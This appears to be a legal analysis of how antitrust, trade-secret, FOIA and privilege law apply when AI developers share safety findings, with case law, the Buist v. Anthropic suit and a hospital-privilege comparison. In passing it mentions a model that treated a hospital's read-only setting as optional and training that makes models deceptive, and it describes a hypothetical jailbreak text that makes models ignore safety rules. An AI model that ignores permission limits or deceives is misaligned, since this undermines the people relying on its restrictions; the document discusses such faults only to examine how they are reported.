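In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes held about 90% of the market in the southeastern United States. When one of them asked, a rival would usually reveal the latest price it had charged or quoted to a particular customer, and it expected the same in return. The companies had not agreed on what prices to charge, and each could stop answering at any time. The Court still held that they had agreed to supply prices on request, and that this agreement had weakened competition because a company that learned a rival's price usually matched it.

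The majority also noted that a few sellers dominated the market, their boxes were nearly identical, and customers chose on price. Three dissenters thought the danger was low, because anyone could enter the business for $50,000 to $75,000 and the number of manufacturers had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years. Frontier developers could not use that argument, since the cost of training a leading model keeps almost everyone else out.

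In 1970 a federal trial court in North Carolina followed up with an order, *United States v. Container Corp. of America, et al*, which barred the companies from exchanging details of sales to identified customers if the purpose or effect was to stabilize prices.

The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted the box makers with two groups it had cleared in 1925. Makers of maple flooring had circulated average costs without naming the parties to any sale. Cement makers had exchanged details about specific customers, but to catch contractors who ordered more cement than a job needed to get a lower price. The cement case is a useful precedent for developers that want to compare the fraudulent accounts used in distillation, because they too would be exchanging customer details to protect themselves from deception. It gives less support to a joint decision to close those accounts.

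In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), makers of plasterboard had phoned one another to check the prices they were offering particular customers. The Supreme Court said that such exchanges are not unlawful per se, because they can sometimes make a market more competitive, and that judges should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. It considered exchanges of current prices the most likely to do harm. Because this was a criminal case, the Court also held that prosecutors must prove intent and cannot rely on an effect on prices alone. An engineer who sends a rival a technical warning in good faith therefore has little reason to fear prosecution, although in a civil suit a harmful effect on competition can be enough.

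A federal appeals court in New York applied the same analysis to pay data in *Todd v. Exxon Corp.* (2001). Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies had shared detailed salary data to hold down the pay of their professional and technical staff. Together, the companies employed 80% to 90% of such staff in the industry. A consultant collected and combined the figures, but some averages covered as few as three companies, and the data included budgets for future salaries. The companies discussed the results at regular meetings and did not give them to their employees. The court let the suit proceed but did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

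These cases suggest how a court would assess an exchange among AI developers.

| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of information | How an attack works or how to run a test | Prices, costs, customers or launch dates |
| Age | Failures of models already on sale | Plans for models not yet released |
| Detail | Combined results that hide each developer's identity | Results for one named developer |
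| Market | Many developers, with easy entry | A few developers that hold most of the market |
| Recipients | The public, or any developer that can keep the information secure | Only the leading rivals |

Safety information fits some of these factors awkwardly. Old prices are safer to share than new ones, but a warning about an attack is useful only if it arrives quickly. Publishing prices helps customers, but developers may need to keep an unrepaired weakness secret because attackers could exploit it. A sensible court would not count speed and secrecy against developers when the information has no bearing on their future prices or release dates. *Antitrust Implications of the Exchange of Price Information Among Competitors* quotes a more general point that Justice Louis Brandeis made decades earlier, that the Sherman Act "certainly does not command that competition shall be pursued blindly".

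### When competition itself is said to be dangerous

Developers that restrict competition for the sake of safety have a harder precedent to overcome, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited members from quoting prices before a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public.

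The Court refused to consider whether that was true. Under the rule of reason, it said, a judge asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and may not consider whether competition itself is good. It added that exempting dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act. MTSU's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978)*, a university encyclopedia entry, reports that the Court also rejected the society's free speech defense under the First Amendment.

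Safety can still matter under the decision, because companies can argue that a joint project benefits competition by making their products better or helping customers compare them. The Court accepted that some professional rules might be lawful for this reason. A year later, the Ninth Circuit upheld a National Hockey League rule that barred players blind in one eye, finding that the rule was mainly about safety and had little effect on competition. A shared test for dangerous AI abilities would be easier to defend on these grounds than an agreement to keep a product from customers.

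Felstead suggests another possible limit, that a court might be more lenient toward a carefully monitored pause because the risks of frontier AI could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had not bought anything. But the 1978 Court had in mind projects such as bridges, whose collapse can also kill people who never hired the engineer. A judge who wanted to treat AI differently would have to explain why the size of the danger matters under a rule that excludes danger from the analysis.

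Some antitrust specialists would not want an antitrust judge to decide how dangerous AI is. One member of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel worried that if courts let a goal unrelated to competition justify harm to competition, they would soon have to weigh many other such goals. Another preferred direct regulation of frontier models, because the developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives.

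### A warning about a new attack

Suppose one of five leading developers discovers a passage of text that makes its model ignore safety rules, and the text also works on the other four developers' models. An engineer sends the four rivals the text, an explanation of why it works and a suggested fix.

A court would apply the rule of reason and very probably uphold the exchange. The message contains nothing about prices, customers or launch dates, so it gives the recipients no reason to compete less. Customers of all five companies get safer products. Even if the five hold most of the market, concentration matters mainly when the information would help companies coordinate.

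A plaintiff could still argue that the exchange weakens competition on safety. A developer whose model resisted the attack might have used that fact to win customers, and developers that had to share every such advantage would have less reason to invest in finding the next one. The US government made a similar complaint in 1969 about the car makers' royalty-free sharing of pollution-control patents. Developers can answer this argument by keeping the exchange voluntary and letting each company decide what to share, how to repair its own model and when to release the repair.

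The companies might also agree not to publish the attack until all five had repaired their models, as software companies often do with vulnerabilities. Such an agreement would delay a publication that could help attackers, but each developer could still sell its products and release its own repair before the others do. An agreement to release all the repairs on the same day would be riskier, as the car makers' case suggests.

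A smaller developer might complain if the five refused to warn it. The companies could reduce that risk by opening the channel to any developer that met reasonable security rules. A neutral intermediary, such as an industry body with its own technical staff, could also remove customers' names and commercial remarks before passing warnings on. The companies would not need an intermediary to make a warning lawful, but using one would reassure a lawyer who could not listen to every call.

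No reported US decision appears to condemn companies merely for exchanging safety information. The closest American example, the car makers' case, ended in a settlement, and its central allegation was that the companies had agreed to delay safer equipment. The lack of cases is encouraging but not conclusive, because cautious lawyers may have stopped the exchanges that would have tested the law, and a weak complaint may settle before a judge writes an opinion. Felstead's list of ways developers could cooperate includes both *incident sharing* and a *developmental pause*, but the two carry very different legal risks.

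### Test results for unreleased models

Suppose the five developers agree to exchange safety test results every month for models they have not yet released. The results include each model's name, its scores on tests of coding and biological knowledge, and the date the company expects to finish testing.

The engineers may want this information only to recognize dangerous abilities early, but it could also change commercial decisions. One developer might plan to release its next model in March because it expects a rival to release a similar one in April. If the monthly results show that the rival's model has failed a safety test and will not be ready before September, the developer can keep selling its old model and wait until August to release the new one. Customers would then get the better model five months later, even though nobody agreed to delay it.

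The companies have agreed only to exchange information, so a court would still start with the rule of reason. But almost every factor would count against them, because the information is about future products, identifies each company and goes only to a few leading rivals. A suit would have a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, as *Todd* did. The outcome would then depend on evidence of how the companies used the results. If their internal messages showed that executives used the scores to choose release dates, the companies could lose. If the messages also showed that the executives had promised one another to wait, the plaintiffs could argue for the per se rule.

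The developers could keep most of the safety benefit by changing how they share results. Each could send its results to an independent testing body, which would warn the others if a training method had produced a dangerous ability, without saying whose model had it or when that model would be ready. The full scores could follow after release, when they would reveal much less about future plans. If a developer's own experts had to see a rival's results sooner, the developer could choose people with no role in pricing or product launches and bar them from discussing the results with colleagues who had such a role.

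An intermediary helps only if it removes the sensitive detail. In *Todd*, using a consultant did not protect the oil companies, because the combined data could still reveal a good deal about a small group of competitors. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected detailed figures from competing meat processors and sold them back as reports. Five AI developers are also a small group, so even an anonymous statement that one unreleased model is unusually good at biology could identify its maker if only one company is known to be working on biology. The testing body would therefore have to judge how much each warning reveals.

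### An agreement to wait 60 days

Finally, suppose the five developers agree to wait at least 60 days after training a new model before releasing it, so that outside researchers can test it. This is an agreement about output, and sharing information is only a small part of it.

Felstead thinks a court might apply the per se rule. He quotes the U.S. Supreme Court's statement in a 1984 case about televised college football that agreements between rivals to limit output are ordinarily unlawful per se. The developers could point out that the Court used the rule of reason in that case because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams cooperate. But the Court still struck down the limits on television broadcasts, and an AI developer can release a model without help from its competitors.

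Under the rule of reason, the developers would have to show that the delay benefits competition. They could argue that customers trust and buy more AI products when testers have had time to find faults. That argument is legitimate, but each company could offer the same benefit on its own and advertise it. If the developers replied that none could wait while the others released without losing business, they would be arguing that competition is the problem, the same defense that failed for the engineers. The agreement would therefore be hard to defend under either test.

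The possible damages help explain why lawyers would be nervous. If 10 million subscribers each paid $20 a month, and a jury found that the agreement had made two months of service worth 10% less, the loss would be $40 million. Treble damages would bring that to $120 million. Each developer could be liable for the whole sum and could not make the others pay a share.

Felstead compares the legal risk of several ways to organize a pause, based on a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their plan, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models. All of them resume once they have dealt with the danger and the models meet agreed safety limits. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, under pressure from public opinion, because there is no agreement. The risk is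 much higher if the companies sign a contract to stop. Separate contracts with a shared auditor carry a risk somewhere in between.

His most important point is that the features that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Developers would want firm promises, a duty to tell each other about failed tests, a way to check that rivals had stopped, and penalties for cheating. A looser arrangement is safer in court but may not change anyone's behavior. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every developer to stop training its most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer stopped training.

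The developers could redesign the 60-day agreement in at least two ways, neither fully satisfactory. They could drop the agreement and announce their own testing periods separately. This would be lawful if they made the decisions independently, but one company could shorten its period as soon as a rival moved ahead. Alternatively, they could make the delay part of a joint testing project and limit it to the models in that project. A court would then ask whether the project needed the delay, and the developers would have to explain why researchers could not finish their tests after release.

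A law requiring the delay would be the safest change. As Felstead notes, companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring with one another. Informal encouragement from officials would not be enough. In 1940 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to raise prices, although the companies said government officials had known of and approved the program. The Schiff–Banks bill would take a middle course by allowing companies to agree on a delay after notifying the Justice Department.

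### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The dispute over coordinated delays reached court on September 18, 2026, when four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent other subscribers across the country. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under Section 1 of the Sherman Act and want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

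*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes the events that the plaintiffs treat as an agreement. On September 12, Amodei published his essay calling for "industry-wide coordination" to limit the pace of AI progress. Within about an hour, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, shared the proposal and wrote "Dario is right." Altman said he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI would take the plan's first step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward.

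The plaintiffs say the companies had begun to coordinate earlier. They allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several developers, that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

According to Stan, the complaint describes the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Plaintiffs in cartel cases normally have to infer an agreement from secret meetings or suspiciously similar behavior, but here they can quote the chief executives. They also treat Amodei's request for a waiver, and Altman's decision not to wait for one, as evidence of intent.

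Public statements can be evidence of an agreement, but these are ambiguous. An executive who agrees that the industry should slow down has not necessarily promised to slow his own company. The first step in Amodei's plan was to admit outside evaluators, so Altman's commitment to that step was not a commitment to delay anything. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because OpenAI's policy chief named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the companies OpenAI had been working with. Musk's short post is the main reported evidence that his company took part.

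The waiver request is also weaker evidence than it first appears. A company may ask for legal protection because the law is unclear, without believing that it is breaking the law. US law also generally protects companies that petition the government together, even when they want rules that would reduce competition. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that signatories of the July statement were partly asking for government help with an international slowdown, so the defendants will probably argue that this protection covers the statement. The plaintiffs have tried to avoid the problem by accepting that the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption. A judge could still admit the requests as evidence of what the companies intended in their private dealings, but the plaintiffs would need to prove those dealings separately.

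The plaintiffs also have difficulty showing that they have lost money. They argue that subscribers pay for a steady stream of improvements, so an agreement to improve more slowly gives them less for the same monthly fee. Levine points out that they admit the alleged agreement was too recent to have affected the products on sale. To calculate damages, an expert would have to estimate how good the models would have become without the agreement and how much subscribers would have valued the difference. An injunction requires only a threatened injury, so the plaintiffs' request for one may be easier to sustain than their claim for damages.

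If the plaintiffs can prove that the companies agreed to slow down, however, *Professional Engineers* would make it hard for the defendants to argue that the slowdown was justified because AI is dangerous. The plaintiffs have anticipated that argument. Huamani reports that they do not object if each company slows its own work, but say the companies may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Anthropic has argued that a company that stops alone merely changes who is in the lead. Both claims could be true, in which case a jointly agreed pause might be useful but still illegal.

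The plaintiffs had served all four companies by October 3, and the companies' responses were due on October 14 and 15. By early December the court did not appear to have ruled on the merits or certified a class. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins is due to hold the first case conference on December 23.

*Buist* is evidence that companies risk a lawsuit when they talk about slowing down together, even in public. The plaintiffs make no claim about technical warnings. But if engineers sent warnings through the same working group in which executives discussed the pace of development, the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand all of the group's records in discovery and cite its meetings as opportunities to make a deal. A developer can reduce that risk by giving warnings their own channel, with different participants and a written rule against discussing release plans.

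### European Union law

A developer that sells its models in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It bans agreements and looser forms of coordination that have the object or effect of restricting competition. An agreement to slow AI development closely fits one of its examples, arrangements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

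EU law can be stricter than US law on information exchange. If the European Commission finds that an exchange restricts competition by object, it does not have to prove any harmful effect. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, exchanges about future prices, production or strategy can fall into this category. A single meeting may be enough to break the law, and a company that receives a rival's plans without objecting may also break it, because the authorities can presume that it will take the information into account.

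The warning about the new attack would probably be lawful under these rules, since it contains only technical information and doesn't reveal a rival's commercial plans. Sharing the monthly test results would be legally riskier than in the United States, because the Commission could treat them as a disclosure of future products and condemn the exchange without showing that anyone had changed a release date. The guidelines recommend precautions much like those that would help in a US court, including combined data, independent intermediaries and small teams that keep sensitive details away from commercial staff.

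The 60-day agreement would look like a restriction by object, but the developers could ask for an exemption under Article 101(3), which has no exact equivalent under the US per se rule. They would have to prove that the agreement contributes to better products or technical progress, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. Indispensability would be the hardest to prove because, as in the United States, each developer could test its own model for 60 days without an agreement.

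European law lets companies count benefits to the wider public a little more readily. The 2023 guidelines allow them to count some collective benefits of sustainability agreements, such as cleaner air, if the consumers harmed by an agreement are also among those who benefit. Developers could argue by analogy that their customers would share in the benefit of avoiding an AI catastrophe. But the guidelines were not written for AI safety, and the companies would need evidence that a 60-day delay reduced the danger.

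The closest European case again concerns pollution from cars. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which was not fined because it had reported the cartel. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies discussed systems that inject a liquid called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel before a refill, and assured one another that they would not compete to clean the exhaust better than the law required.

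The Commission objected to only some of the companies' cooperation. It told them they could standardize the opening through which drivers refill the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop software to control the dose. By the same reasoning, AI developers could adopt a common format for incident reports or build a shared test for dangerous abilities, but they could not agree not to make their models safer than regulators require.

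## Trade secrets and information given to governments

The developer could probably send its pump report to rivals without breaking competition law, but it might still refuse because the report could help them build a better product. Many safety findings are also trade secrets. An explanation of why a model ignored a read-only setting may show how the developer trained the model, how its safeguards work or what an unreleased model can do. Even a failure can be a valuable secret, because a rival that learns which expensive training method makes models deceptive can avoid paying to try it.

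Monsanto had given the EPA health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) the U.S. Supreme Court treated the trade secrets in that data as the company's property. The Court also explained that an owner loses such property by disclosing it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. A nondisclosure agreement creates that duty and so preserves the secret. If an outside tester who signed one leaks a safeguard's design, the developer can sue, but a court cannot make the design secret again once it is widely known.

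### Which findings a developer can afford to share

The competitive harm from sharing a finding depends on what a rival could learn from it and whether the rival could have learned the same thing by using the product.

| Finding | Claim to trade secret protection | Cheapest way to share it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A prompt that defeats a model's safety rules | Weak. It shows little about how the developer built the model, and any user might find it. | Send it privately to other developers, then publish it after the repair. |
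| A failure rate | Weak for a model on sale, because rivals can run the test themselves. Stronger for an unreleased model. | Publish it at release. |
| A cause traced to training data | Strong if it reveals the sources, the mixture or the method. | Describe the kind of example that caused the fault, without the dataset. |
| A safeguard's design | Strong. Attackers could use it too. | Show it to a tester under a nondisclosure agreement, and give others the general principle. |
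| A release date | Strong until the announcement, then worthless. | Leave it out of warnings to rivals. Tell a regulator in confidence if it needs time to test. |

An engineer can often warn others about a fault without revealing a trade secret. The pump developer could tell rivals that its model treated a hospital's read-only setting as optional, and suggest a test for the same fault, without describing the training data. Sharing a safeguard this way would be harder, because a rival may need the secret details to copy it.

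### A report in a federal agency's files

Suppose the developer sends the full report to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department division that assesses AI models (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). A reporter could request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the 1966 law that gives the public a right to federal records. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from someone outside the federal government.

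"Trade secret" has a narrower meaning under the exemption than in ordinary trade secret law. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., limits the term to a secret and valuable plan, formula, process or device for making a product. That court held in one case that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets, because they described the product and not how the company made it. By the same reasoning, an AI model's failure rate would not qualify, though a training method might.

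The agency would therefore usually have to show that the report is commercial and confidential. Courts have disagreed about whether records of safety and compliance are commercial. In 2018 a federal judge in Washington accepted that a description of one company's compliance program was commercial, but in 2021 a judge in New York rejected the same claim about Volkswagen's program because the government had not tied it to matters such as sales or profits. In 1998 a court in Illinois denied protection to records of medical emergencies on airline flights, which it regarded as chance events that merely happened on planes. The engineer's analysis of the permission check would probably count as commercial because it concerns the developer's own product, but the account of what happened at the hospital is less likely to.

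The leading case on voluntary safety reports, *Critical Mass*, came from the nuclear industry. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which wrote reports on problems at members' plants. INPO voluntarily gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in confidence. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, requested them. The NRC refused, arguing that releasing the reports would make it harder to obtain such information in future.

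Under a 1974 precedent, information was confidential if releasing it would impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information or cause the company substantial competitive harm. Two panels of the appeals court in Washington found that the government had not proved its case, according to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992). The first panel asked for evidence of exactly how disclosure would lower the quality of the reports.

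The full court then voted seven to four to change the test. It kept the 1974 test for information that a company must provide, but held that information a company gives voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. INPO's reports met the new test even though the NRC had the power to demand such information. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote the dissent.

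In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much each grocery store received in food stamps. The U.S. Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm test for all submissions, voluntary or compulsory. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner "customarily and actually" keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

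The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* tells agencies to consider whether they gave one, and accepts that an agency's long practice of protecting similar records can count as an implied assurance. A company that knows the agency intends to publish the company's information cannot later call it confidential.

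A developer that wants this protection should get a written assurance before it sends anything. It should also restrict access inside the company, because courts look at how the owner treats the information. An engineer's post in a Slack channel that thousands of employees can read would have a weaker claim to protection than a marked file that ten people can open. Even then, some uncertainty would remain, because since 2016 an agency has also had to foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, and courts disagree about what kind of harm it must show.

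### Why the patient's lawyers could still get it

Exemption 4 of FOIA limits what an agency must give the public, but the injured patient's lawyers can demand the developer's own copy in discovery. They may also be able to get the agency's copy, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Friedman v. Bache Halsey Stuart Shields* (1984) that a FOIA exemption does not by itself create a privilege in a lawsuit.

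If the developer's lawyers had commissioned the report and it was privileged, giving it to the agency would usually waive the privilege, because most courts reject selective waiver, as the law firm K&L Gates notes. A company might not avoid waiver by arguing that it had to disclose the material. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology made that argument after giving privileged material to a Defense Department audit agency. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, said MIT had made its choice when it became a defense contractor, according to Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators*. A court might reason the same way about a developer that accepted government testing as a condition of a federal contract.

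Congress solved this problem for banks with a 2006 provision, later extended to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It lets a bank give privileged documents to its federal, state or foreign supervisors during the supervisory process and keep the privilege against everyone else. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that banks would otherwise have to choose between obeying their regulators and protecting their legal advice. Another provision lets federal agencies share such documents with one another without waiving the privilege. According to JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, bank supervisors can also interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full, whereas privilege usually limits such interviews in Justice Department or securities investigations.

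The bank rule only preserves a privilege that already exists. A similar rule for AI would protect an account that the developer's general counsel had requested, but not the engineer's original post, which was never privileged.

CAISSI is not on the banking statute's list of supervisors, and California's SB 53 has no equivalent rule for reports to the state. It is unclear whether any other law provides such a rule for an AI testing agency. A promise of confidentiality from the agency might satisfy *Argus Leader* but would rarely preserve the privilege.

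Outsiders cannot easily find out what the federal government has promised developers. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Tucker (2026) also reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the government's process with the companies remained confidential.

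### Redaction in California and the European Union

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish some safety documents but lets them redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret. They must keep the original text for five years but do not have to send it to the state.

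Separate rules cover information the state receives. Only officials with a specific need to know may read large developers' reports on the risks of using their own models internally. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets and security. None of these rules creates a privilege, and the duty to keep an unredacted copy ensures that one will exist for the patient's lawyers to request.

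The EU AI Act gives regulators more access. Article 78 requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only the data they strictly need. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice promise to give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions in the model reports. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A separate EU law on access to documents allows an institution to refuse a request if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act has no such public interest override.

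Developers were leaving out sensitive details before these rules existed. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Readers could not tell which reason applied to which omission. SB 53 may not change this, because it requires only summaries of risk assessments, and a developer can leave a detail out of a summary without marking a redaction.

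Some developers have shown an outside evaluator information they withheld from the public. When Anthropic published a pilot report in October 2025 on the risk of sabotage by its models, it redacted some passages but let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review a fuller version. Earlier that year, METR had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 under a nondisclosure agreement that let it examine sensitive information. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve its published account.

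### Can anyone check a claim of secrecy?

Critics object that companies call too much information secret and that outsiders cannot test a claim about text they cannot read. Justice Stephen Breyer made a similar point in his partial dissent in *Argus Leader*, summarized in the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). He would have required proof of genuine economic harm, not mere embarrassment, because otherwise a business and an agency could withhold information from the public simply by agreeing to do so. Under the majority's test, a developer might protect an embarrassing failure rate as easily as a valuable training method, provided the information was commercial.

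Sharing safety information confidentially could mean that the public is never warned. In the nuclear industry, *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC sometimes issued no public notice about a safety problem if INPO had already warned its members. It counted about 12 such cases in two years. Plant operators received the warnings, but people living near the plants may not have known about the problems. In AI, CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so a developer's confidential report might never lead to a public warning.

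Defenders of confidentiality reply that the government would learn less without it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority in *Argus Leader* that assurances of privacy may persuade companies to cooperate and supply vital information. This argument is plausible for voluntary reports, although the government twice failed to prove it in *Critical Mass*. It is weaker for reports that the law requires.

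They can also point out that some people can check. A judge in a FOIA case can read the disputed document in private, and the agency must justify withholding it. In California, the attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer publishes a document that does not comply with SB 53, which could include one with unjustified redactions. The law also forbids developers to punish safety staff who report a violation to the attorney general. But a judge acts only if someone sues, and the attorney general may not suspect a problem unless an employee reports it. The EU's approach is more reliable because the AI Office can compare the full report with the published summary without waiting for a complaint.

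## Privilege for hospital safety records

A US hospital can write a candid analysis of a medical error, send it to outside experts and still withhold it from the injured patient's lawyers. Most courts have refused to create a self-critical analysis privilege for other businesses, but Congress gave health care providers something close to one in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals have used the Act long enough to give some evidence of whether a privilege increases reporting and whether more reporting makes patients safer.

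### Origins of the 2005 Act

Congress was responding to *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health policy. The institute estimated that errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 patients a year in US hospitals, and it blamed badly designed systems more than careless individuals. It recommended that hospitals be required to tell their states about errors that caused death or serious harm, and that they report lesser errors and near misses voluntarily. To encourage candor, it asked Congress to stop litigants from obtaining the safety data that hospitals analyzed or shared.

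Congress adopted the voluntary part of this plan and left compulsory reporting to the states. Most states already had a privilege for peer review, in which doctors evaluate their colleagues' work. But those privileges differ from state to state, and federal courts do not have to apply them in cases under federal law. A hospital that sent its analysis to experts elsewhere could not be sure that the privilege would still apply.

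### How an analysis becomes privileged

The Act, in the United States Code's *Patient Safety Improvement* (2011), relies on three defined terms. One is the *patient safety organization*, a public or private body that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has listed as qualified to collect and study reports of errors. It must employ qualified staff, have contracts with more than one health care provider and renew its certification every three years. Health insurers cannot run one. Hospitals choose whether to join, and the organizations receive no federal money for this work.

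A *patient safety evaluation system* is the hospital's process for collecting, managing and analyzing information to report to such an organization. In practice it is often a secure database with rules about who may use it.

The Act protects information called *patient safety work product*, which a hospital creates by preparing a report, analysis or statement for a patient safety organization and then sending it. Under a 2008 HHS rule, the protection begins when the hospital enters the information in its evaluation system, so staff can finish an analysis before sending it. The Act also covers the organization's own analysis, and documents that reveal deliberations within the hospital's evaluation system, even if the hospital never sends them.

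Nobody can obtain work product through discovery, a subpoena or a public-records request, or use it as evidence in a civil case. The rule applies in both state and federal courts. Sharing work product in a way the Act permits does not waive the privilege, as sharing usually would with attorney-client privilege, and the recipient must protect the material too.

The Act does not protect medical records, billing and discharge information, or any other original record about a patient or provider. It also excludes information that a hospital collects or keeps separately from its evaluation system, even if the hospital sends a copy to a patient safety organization. Hospitals must still keep the records and make the reports that other laws require.

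Work product is confidential as well as privileged, so a hospital generally may not publish it. The main exceptions allow disclosure for safety work, approved research, reports to the Food and Drug Administration, and accreditation. A hospital can also release a version that identifies nobody, though that version loses its protection. It can release the original document if every provider identified in it agrees. In a criminal case, a judge can allow work product to be used after checking in private that it contains important evidence of a crime and that the evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

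Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses work product that identifies a provider, a patient or the person who made the report can face a civil penalty. Congress set the maximum at $10,000 for each violation, and HHS has since raised it for inflation. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicted in a 2005 note, *New Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 Enacted*, that HHS might impose few penalties because it would have to show such a high degree of fault. The Act also forbids hospitals to punish employees who report errors in good faith, and an employee fired for reporting can sue to get the job back.

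### A medication error

Suppose a nurse gives a patient 10,000 units of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, instead of 1,000. The hospital keeps vials of both strengths in the same drawer, and their labels look alike. The patient bleeds internally and needs surgery. Three months earlier, a pharmacist had emailed the purchasing manager to complain about the labels.

The nurse records the dose and the bleeding in the patient's chart, then enters an event report in the hospital's safety database. A safety team interviews the staff and writes an analysis, in which it attributes the error to the drawer and the labels and mentions the pharmacist's email. The hospital sends the analysis to its patient safety organization, which finds similar errors at four other hospitals and advises all its members to store the two strengths apart. State law also requires the hospital to report serious harm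 within 15 days, so it fills in the state's form separately.

| Record | Can the patient's lawyers obtain it? |
| --- | --- |
| The patient's chart | Yes. |
| The pharmacist's email | Yes. It existed separately, even if the hospital later gave the safety organization a copy. |
| The report to the state | The 2005 Act does not protect it, though state law may. |
| The nurse's entry in the safety database | Usually no, unless the hospital also relies on it to meet a legal duty. |
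| The safety team's analysis | No. |
| The safety organization's findings | No, except for a published version that identifies nobody. |

The lawyers can also question the nurse under oath about what happened. But if the pharmacist had complained through the safety database instead of by email, the lawyers could not obtain the complaint and, as in the pump case, might not know to ask about it. A hospital that encourages staff to put everyday warnings in the database may learn more from them, but it also makes the warnings harder for an injured patient to find.

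### Records that state law requires

Crowell & Moring also warned that hospitals might struggle to tell work product from "separate" information. The firm counted 22 states with error-reporting systems, all but one of them mandatory. If a hospital used one incident report both for the state and for its own safety review, a court would have to decide whether the report was privileged.

Kentucky's highest court faced this problem in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014). The family of a woman who died after spine surgery wanted a report that a nurse had entered in the hospital's safety system. The court held that the Act does not protect reports that hospitals create to comply with state law, according to *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), a study by the HHS Office of Inspector General. A Kentucky hospital therefore could not make a required report privileged by storing it in a protected database.

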